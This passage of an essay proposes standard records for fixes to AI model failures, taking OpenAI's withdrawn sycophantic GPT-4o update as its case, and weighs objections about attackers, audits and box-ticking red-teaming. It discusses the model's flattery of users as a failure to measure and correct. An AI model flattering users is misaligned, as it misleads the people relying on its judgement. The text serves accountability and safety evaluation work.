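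OpenAI could have filled in the blanks with a small test. Suppose HH gave a flattering answer to 20% of a set of questions and GG did so 10% of the time. By the earlier formula for comparing versions, about 200 conversations with each would usually reveal the difference. Testing both versions under both the old prompt and the new one would take 800 conversations, and would also show how much the prompt edit had contributed. The company may have run a similar test privately. If it did, adding the four percentages to its account would have given readers more information about the fix than the general claim that the edit had helped.

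For the side-effects field, OpenAI would instead run its ordinary evaluations of maths, coding and writing on each combination. It would also give each one a set of plans that deserve praise, to check that the new prompt hadn't made ChatGPT needlessly harsh.

The proposed record has no separate field for the cause, because nobody had established the cause when OpenAI wrote its account. A developer always knows what it changed, but usually knows the cause only if it has tested the components separately. Listing suspected causes in the uncertainty field lets a company write an honest record within days and revise it later. For GPT-4o, the first version would list the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, fresher data and memory as possible causes. A revision could give more weight to the thumbs signal, as the New York Times did in November, and cite the experiment that justified doing so.

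Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer on their form, but a record of a fix would need more precise answers, such as "not measured", "withheld" and "could not determine". In OpenAI's case, the blank for attempts before release means that nobody measured sycophancy, while the blank for the retest could mean that nobody ran one or that the company kept the result private. Feffer and colleagues already want organisers to justify anything they withhold.

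### Objections to keeping such records

The most serious worry is that records of failures would help attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target, so FLARE-AI lets people create reports on their own computers and stores none of them centrally. The drawback is that nobody then holds the full history needed to trace a fix years later.

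A confidential deposit with a regulator, a government institute or a trusted non-profit would keep that history in one place. Developers would deposit the full record and publish everything except the working attacks. Child sexual abuse material can't go into any deposit because possessing it is illegal. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't take reports of it and directs people who find it to the proper authorities.

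Delayed release is less satisfactory. Researchers often publish a flaw in ordinary software after the company has repaired it, but many weaknesses of language models have no complete repair. A company could instead publish an attack when it retires the model. But the same attack may work on the next model or a competitor's, so the depositor would have to test it on current systems first. For failures that involve no attack, such as flattery or an obsession with goblins, a delay is unnecessary.

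Outsiders also can't verify a company's record of its own tests, since the company chooses what to test and grades the answers. An auditor could rerun a sample of the tests, but would need the old weights, prompt and filters, and Anthropic's promise to preserve its models mentions only the weights. Logs can also be altered. Angulo and colleagues point out that this happened to some of the agents' transcripts in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor needs a record of what entered and left the test environment as well as the model's own log.

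A record can be useful without an audit if it contains enough detail for readers to find contradictions. Anyone who adds up the outcomes can see the problem with the 85% success rate for Llama Scout. Depositing a record when the failure happens would also prevent a company from changing its account later. A note deposited before HH's launch, with the testers' comments attached, would have shown whether anyone had warned OpenAI about sycophancy.

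Another objection is that staff will fill in forms to satisfy a regulator or a customer, and nobody will read them. The Chinese testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described a similar habit of testing only what regulators would check. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming verges on "security theater" when companies present it as an answer to every risk. Records of poor tests would only make the testing look more careful.

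The audit by Angulo and colleagues suggests that badly defined questions are part of the problem. The two coders worked from the same written instructions but often disagreed, with a median kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.21 across the questions. One coder who repeated the work agreed much more closely with their own earlier answers, at 0.84. The coders mostly disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, not about what the document said. A field called "side effects" would have the same problem unless the form specified which tests count. A more specific field, such as "results on 100 harmless requests, before and after", would be harder to fill with reassuring prose.

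Long forms are also more likely to be filled in as a formality. People who report flaws told Longpre's team that they wanted a short form, while people who receive the reports wanted detail, so FLARE-AI requires only six fields. Developers recording a fix could similarly be required to give only the version, the change and the two failure rates. The best safeguard against careless records is to make them useful to the company that keeps them. If engineers rerun the recorded conversations on every new version, they will notice missing or wrong information because the test will fail to run.

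The final objection is that such records would require developers to state causes they don't know. OpenAI couldn't say in May 2025 which change had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and Team B had the same difficulty with its refund chatbot. Requiring a cause would encourage developers to guess, and readers might repeat the guesses as fact.

Stating uncertainty solves most of this problem if the form separates what the developer did from why it worked. A company can answer the first confidently and write "could not determine" for the second. It can also say what it would take to find out, such as one retraining run without users' thumbs ratings. That costs far more than 800 conversations, and a company might reasonably decide that knowing the cause of a withdrawn update isn't worth the money. It could still record that decision, so that an engineer who wants to add user ratings to the reward again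 would know that nobody had tested their effect on flattery separately.
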